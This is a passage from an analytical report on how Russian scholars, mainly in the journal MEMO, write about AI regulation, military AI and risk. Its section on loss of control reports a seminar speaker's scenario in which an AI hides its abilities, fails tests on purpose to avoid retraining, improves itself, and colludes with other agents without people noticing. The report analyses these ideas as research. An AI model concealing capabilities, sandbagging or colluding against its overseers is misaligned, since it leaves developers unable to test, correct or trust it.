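No article turned up in the journal on how the United States, the European Union, China or the United Nations regulate civilian AI. Rozanova's remarks on competition authorities come closest, but they concern pricing methods, some of which need no AI. An article in No. 1 of 2026 on China's model of "cognitive security" may touch on the subject, since the term usually refers to protecting people's thinking from hostile influence. However, IMEMO does not mention AI in its notice of the article.

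Russian work on this question appears in another journal, not in MEMO. *Competition of regulatory paradigms in the field of AI* (Ramich, Potemkina and Demina, 2026) compares a liberal model of regulation with a state-centred one. It also compares how their supporters promote them in the OECD, a club of mostly rich market economies, and in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The United States belongs to both bodies, while China belongs only to the UN agency, so each government has a reason to prefer a different venue, much as Russia prefers Geneva to New York for talks on autonomous weapons.

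## How far do the articles show what Russian experts think about AI?

Russian scholars write about AI regulation and the contest between the United States and China, but a rough count shows that MEMO publishes little of this work.

### Counting the articles

The count covers the 21 issues from No. 12 of 2024, which has Sharikov's article on autonomous weapons, to No. 8 of 2026. Complete contents lists turned up for only two of them, Nos. 2 and 12 of 2025. For twelve others, only a partial list, a short notice or a few main themes turned up: No. 12 of 2024, Nos. 1, 3, 10 and 11 of 2025, and Nos. 1 to 6 and 8 of 2026. Nothing turned up for the remaining seven.

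The two complete issues contain 25 items, including a book review and a history of IMEMO's predecessor, and none has AI in its title. In the February 2025 issue, Rozanova mentions AI in the abstract of her paper on digital prices. A search of the abstracts in IMEMO's list for No. 12 found no mention of it. That makes one item in 25, but with so small a sample the true share could be anything from well under 1% to about 20%.

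The partial lists and notices add three articles, for a total of four on AI or a closely related technology.

| Issue | Article | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| No. 12, 2024 | Sharikov on autonomous weapons | Part of the subject, but not in the title |
| No. 1, 2025 | Varnavskii on robotics | Unclear, as no abstract turned up |
| No. 2, 2025 | Rozanova on digital prices | The abstract |
| No. 3, 2026 | Dementiev on the technological revolution | The first sentence of the English abstract |

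The notices for 2026 suggest that the editors were focused on subjects other than AI. The main themes of No. 4 are Britain, the Chinese currency, Central Asia and China's idea of world order (IMEMO, *World Economy and International Relations. 2026. Vol. 70, No. 4*, 2026). No. 5 opens with demography and gives a lot of space to Donald Trump's administration (IMEMO, 2026). These notices cover only highlights, so they may leave out an article on AI.

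The count also misses whatever authors say about AI in the body of an article. It probably includes every article mainly about AI that had an available abstract, because even a short abstract would normally name the main subject.

In an article on open-source software in No. 12 of 2025, Markov and Romashkina call it one of the foundations of the world economy and warn that the most capable states are learning to manage its development and use it to influence others. Publishing AI models for anyone to download raises much the same questions, but the article's abstract does not mention such models.

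### Money, war and delay

The state pays for much of the research in the journal. The science ministry supported Sharikov's article, and Posazhennikova (2025), in *Benelux Countries*, acknowledges a ministry grant for a project called "Global and Regional Centers of Power in the Emerging World Order". The study of multinational companies by Yurevich, Fedyunina and Simachev received money from the Russian Science Foundation, a state fund. Grants like these probably affect the choice of subject more than the conclusions. A project on centres of power can more easily include work on Benelux defence policy or American rules for autonomous weapons than a study of whether people could keep control of very advanced AI.

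The war in Ukraine restricts authors more directly. Since March 2022, Russian law has punished "false information" about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison. An author who wrote that a Russian drone with automatic targeting had hit the wrong people would be taking a serious risk, even with good evidence. Secrecy was already a problem before the war. In *Man against Machine*, a review of the debate on autonomous weapons, Lipova (2021) wrote that all countries develop these weapons in such secrecy that it is hard to tell how advanced they are.

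No case turned up of the editors rejecting or changing an article on AI for political reasons, but there would be none to find if authors avoided risky subjects in the first place.

Publication is also slow. Sharikov and Posazhennikova each waited about six months between submission and the issue date. Malygina and Zavriev (2025) waited about seven for *Strengthening the BTWC*, on the treaty against biological weapons, and Yurevich and his colleagues waited about nine. Readers without a subscription wait another three months. An article about a particular AI model may therefore describe one that its developer has already replaced.

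But delay explains very little of the gap in the count. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three and a half years before No. 8 of 2026, which was enough time for an author to write several articles about it.

The articles also rely heavily on foreign research. Only one of Sharikov's 17 academic sources, for example, is by a Russian. This shows that Russian scholars still follow Western research closely, but it also makes the articles weaker evidence of a distinct Russian view, because a Russian author and an American one who agree about autonomous weapons may have read the same books.

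### What IMEMO's researchers publish elsewhere

IMEMO also publishes work on AI outside its journal. In *Strategic Review 2025*, Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026) discuss the prospects for military uses of AI, along with the American Golden Dome missile shield and several regional conflicts. Arbatov edited the 362-page yearbook, which IMEMO published jointly with MGIMO.

Five of the yearbook's eleven authors also wrote for MEMO in the last two issues of 2025, but judging by the titles and abstracts, none of their articles was about AI. Bogdanov and Yermakov wrote about a possible arms race in Asia, Dobreva about Iran's allies, Oznobishchev about arms control and Romashkina about open-source software. The yearbook's summary does not name the author of the part on AI. Still, the journal clearly has contributors who either study AI or work alongside people who do.

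Dmitry Stefanovich, who also wrote for the yearbook, wrote about AI and nuclear stability in *Russia in Global Affairs* in 2025. Ivan Danilin, a deputy director of IMEMO, is more concerned with how governments respond to AI. He argues in *Economic and Political Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Development* (2026) that the growing securitization of AI, meaning its treatment as a question of national security, is harming its regulation.

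For example, two governments might both benefit from a common procedure for reporting dangerous failures in AI systems. But once each regards its models as strategic assets, neither wants to share failure reports, because doing so would seem to help an enemy. Officials may also excuse their own companies from rules that would slow them down. Danilin is criticizing policy, but not necessarily Russian policy, since his argument applies at least as well to American export controls.

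*Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which IMEMO's Goffe published in another journal, draws on foreign research about which members of the public welcome AI and which distrust it.

The yearbook and these articles are the place to start for a reader who wants to know what IMEMO's researchers think about AI. Most contributors to MEMO submit work on a region or an economic problem, which may explain the difference even if the editors never decided to avoid AI.

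### Three studies of the wider debate

Lipova, then a doctoral student at Moscow State University, compared what Russian and Western experts had written about autonomous weapons. She found that they agreed on the main points but that the Western debate was far more active. Russian authors focused on practical questions of law, while Western ones paid more attention to ethics. None of the ten Russian works in her reference list appeared in MEMO, and most came from law and military journals.

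Some of the Russian experts in Lipova's review held views that conflict with their government's current positions. Sinyaeva thought states with autonomous weapons might use force more readily, and considered it dangerous to remove people from any decision to kill. Plaksa wanted constant human control, especially over the choice of targets. Dereshko proposed an additional protocol to the UN weapons convention. Lipova concluded that both Russian and Western experts considered existing humanitarian law inadequate for these weapons, whereas the Russian government now says the law applies fully and needs no adaptation.

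Her review is useful mainly as a guide to the arguments. She does not explain how she chose the works, so the agreement she found could partly reflect her selection. She also finished the review before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT.

Nadibaidze and Miotto's 2023 article *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability is What States Make of It* compares American and Russian discourse. They argue that AI has no fixed effect on nuclear stability and that much depends on how each side understands the technology and its rival. On this view, the same early-warning program could reassure a government that thinks its rival is cautious and alarm one that expects an attack. Their evidence predates the current AI models.

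The most recent of the three studies, and the broadest on Russian military thought, is by two Finnish researchers. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, collected Russian articles published between 1 January 2014 and 14 October 2024 from a database of military and security periodicals, and added articles from foreign-policy journals. They coded the references to AI, grouped them by theme and reduced the themes to "core assumptions", which they then compared with Chinese ones. They found seven on the Russian side:

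- AI will improve military command, because it can learn and cope with incomplete information, while older systems follow fixed rules.
- Robots will spread through every kind of combat and replace some soldiers and expensive equipment.
- AI can offset a stronger enemy's advantages at relatively low cost.
- The side with better information, and more power to mislead its opponent, will win.
- AI will change military power fundamentally. Some authors expect weapons to become five to fifteen times more effective.
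- AI affects nuclear deterrence, for instance by making it easier to destroy an enemy's missiles or leadership in a first strike.
- Russia needs its own AI to remain a sovereign great power.

The figure of five to fifteen times is hard to assess without knowing what "effective" means. For example, an air-defence gun that hits ten times as many drones isn't ten times as useful if the enemy can send twenty times as many.

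Puranen and Kukkola looked for ideas that many authors share, and this method tends to hide disagreement. They concede that Russian writers seldom explicitly link AI to a cheap "asymmetric" response, so this assumption depends more on interpretation than the others do. They also warn that military theorists do not always describe what the armed forces are preparing for. Before 2022, many theorists wrote about winning through information, while the army kept buying weapons for limited conventional wars.

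All three studies found that Russian experts take AI seriously as a military technology, and none found a uniquely Russian way of thinking about it. Lipova saw a close match between Russian and Western views. Puranen and Kukkola found that the Russian idea of AI in military command was similar in substance to the Chinese one, and that the West had heavily influenced earlier Russian theory.

Lipova's authors and those in the Finnish study differ on how much the risks matter. Many of Lipova's authors were lawyers, who wanted new rules. The military authors in the Finnish study acknowledged the danger of an arms race but thought falling behind would be worse. The two groups could easily hold these views at the same time, so the difference need not mean that Russian opinion changed between 2021 and 2024.

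MEMO's few articles on AI match this picture only in part. Sharikov worries that cheap weapons could upset the military balance. The military writers similarly think AI can offset a stronger enemy's advantages, but they also see an opportunity for Russia. None of the AI articles found in the journal discusses nuclear deterrence, which is prominent in the Finnish study.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

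A search of the journal found no discussion of people losing control over advanced AI. People who worry about this usually mean an AI system that its makers can no longer correct or switch off, and that pursues aims they did not intend. The nearest idea in the journal is a warning by Altmann and Sauer, whom Sharikov cites, that automated weapons could escalate a clash by acting too fast, even while working as designed.

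Other Russian authors have mentioned this danger, often to play it down. In 2021, Lipova described the fear that AI might surpass its creators and escape their control and understanding, but wrote that most experts thought this would take an unlikely combination of circumstances. She considered it far more realistic that governments or companies would use autonomous weapons to hide their aims and avoid responsibility. The military authors in the Finnish study mostly rejected the idea of "terminator" androids and expected autonomous combat robots to take another 10 to 15 years to develop.

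These judgements are old for a field that changes as quickly as AI. Experts who in 2021 thought machines were unlikely to surpass humans had not seen AI systems write software or prove theorems, and some may have changed their minds.

In December 2025, the subject came up at a seminar in Moscow held by PIR Center, a Russian think tank on international security, and MGIMO. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the think tank's advisory board, said that an AI system might realise it had surpassed human intelligence and "choose to conceal this fact", according to PIR Center (2025). It would then train itself, each version more capable than the last, and people might notice too late to intervene.

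Her argument has two independent steps. To hide its abilities, a system would have to recognise when people were testing it and have a reason to do badly. To improve itself quickly, it would need to be good at AI research and have enough computing power. A system could hide its abilities without improving itself quickly, for example by failing a test on purpose to avoid further training. If it did both, its developers would be relying on tests that no longer measured what it could do.

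Tseshkovskaya also told the seminar that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values. A student asked whether several AI agents could keep one another in check. She replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, thinks this would not work, because the agents might detect one another's hidden aims and cooperate without people noticing.

She was explaining mostly Western ideas to master's students, so the seminar is weak evidence of how many Russian experts share them. She was more informative when another student asked whether Russia has a broad debate like the Western one. She said that it does, but that it is "more closed" and takes place in expert circles and in the AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies that drew up a plan for regulating AI until 2030. She added that the debate looks smaller than it is because Russian developers speak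 in public less often.

If she is right, no academic journal would give a full picture of Russian thinking about AI. This is hard to check because outsiders have no access to a closed debate. Companies that help to write the rules may also have less interest in discussing dangers that would justify strict rules. Tseshkovskaya herself said that the main obstacle to limiting the use of AI for biological weapons is the reluctance of big technology companies to accept strict regulation.

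The danger has also come up in Russian academic journals. *Key trends in the development of artificial intelligence in the global economy* (2025) considers whether AI will dominate humanity and what existential risks it poses, but it does so through a dialogue with ChatGPT. A chatbot's answers are poor evidence about the future and don't show what Russian experts think. In *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, Pomozova and Litvak (2025) refer to a "global threat" from AI, which they connect with AI being partly an agent and partly not. Their article on Taiwan as a neocolonial problem appeared in MEMO the same year, but they published their work on AI in *Russia in Global Affairs*.

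Censorship is unlikely to be the reason MEMO's articles don't discuss loss of control. A speaker raised the subject at the seminar, which was held with the foreign ministry's university, and PIR Center published her remarks in English. MEMO's economists and regional specialists more likely regard the question as outside their field.

### Independent scholarship or official policy?

There is a reasonable case for reading the journal as independent scholarship. Its peer review is double-blind, and its editorial board includes scholars from Western universities. Rozanova and Dementiev write about ordinary economic questions related to AI, and their conclusions do not obviously serve the government. Sharikov focuses on the dangers of autonomous weapons, while Russian diplomats want more attention paid to the weapons' benefits.

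Even on sensitive subjects, authors sometimes include facts that are awkward for Moscow. In his article on arms control in No. 12 of 2025, Oznobishchev writes that Russia has partly "curtailed" its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. In the same issue, Meliantsev praises the growth of the BRICS+ countries, which include Russia and China, but by his figures their productivity is only a little over two fifths of the rich countries' level.

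The same issue also supports the opposite reading. Oznobishchev's abstract lists several American withdrawals from treaties, including the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, but omits that Russia left that treaty too, in 2021. An article on energy by I. I. Sechin, presumably Igor Sechin, the head of the state oil company Rosneft, calls Western climate policy partly neocolonial and recommends a "sovereign" energy policy. Pomozova and Litvak also describe American policy towards Taiwan as neocolonial. Russian leaders often describe the West in these terms, though a scholar can sincerely agree with them.

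On AI, official influence is easier to see in what the articles leave out than in what they say. In 2021, Lipova discussed Russian systems by name, including the Uran-9 combat robot and the nuclear-powered underwater drone Poseidon, and quoted the defence minister's claim that Russia had robots able to fight on their own. In 2024, when Russia was at war and using drones every day, Sharikov's article on the transatlantic debate had no section on Russia. Two articles are too few to establish a trend, but the omission is consistent with wartime caution, and it does not show that Russian experts have no opinion about their own country's weapons.
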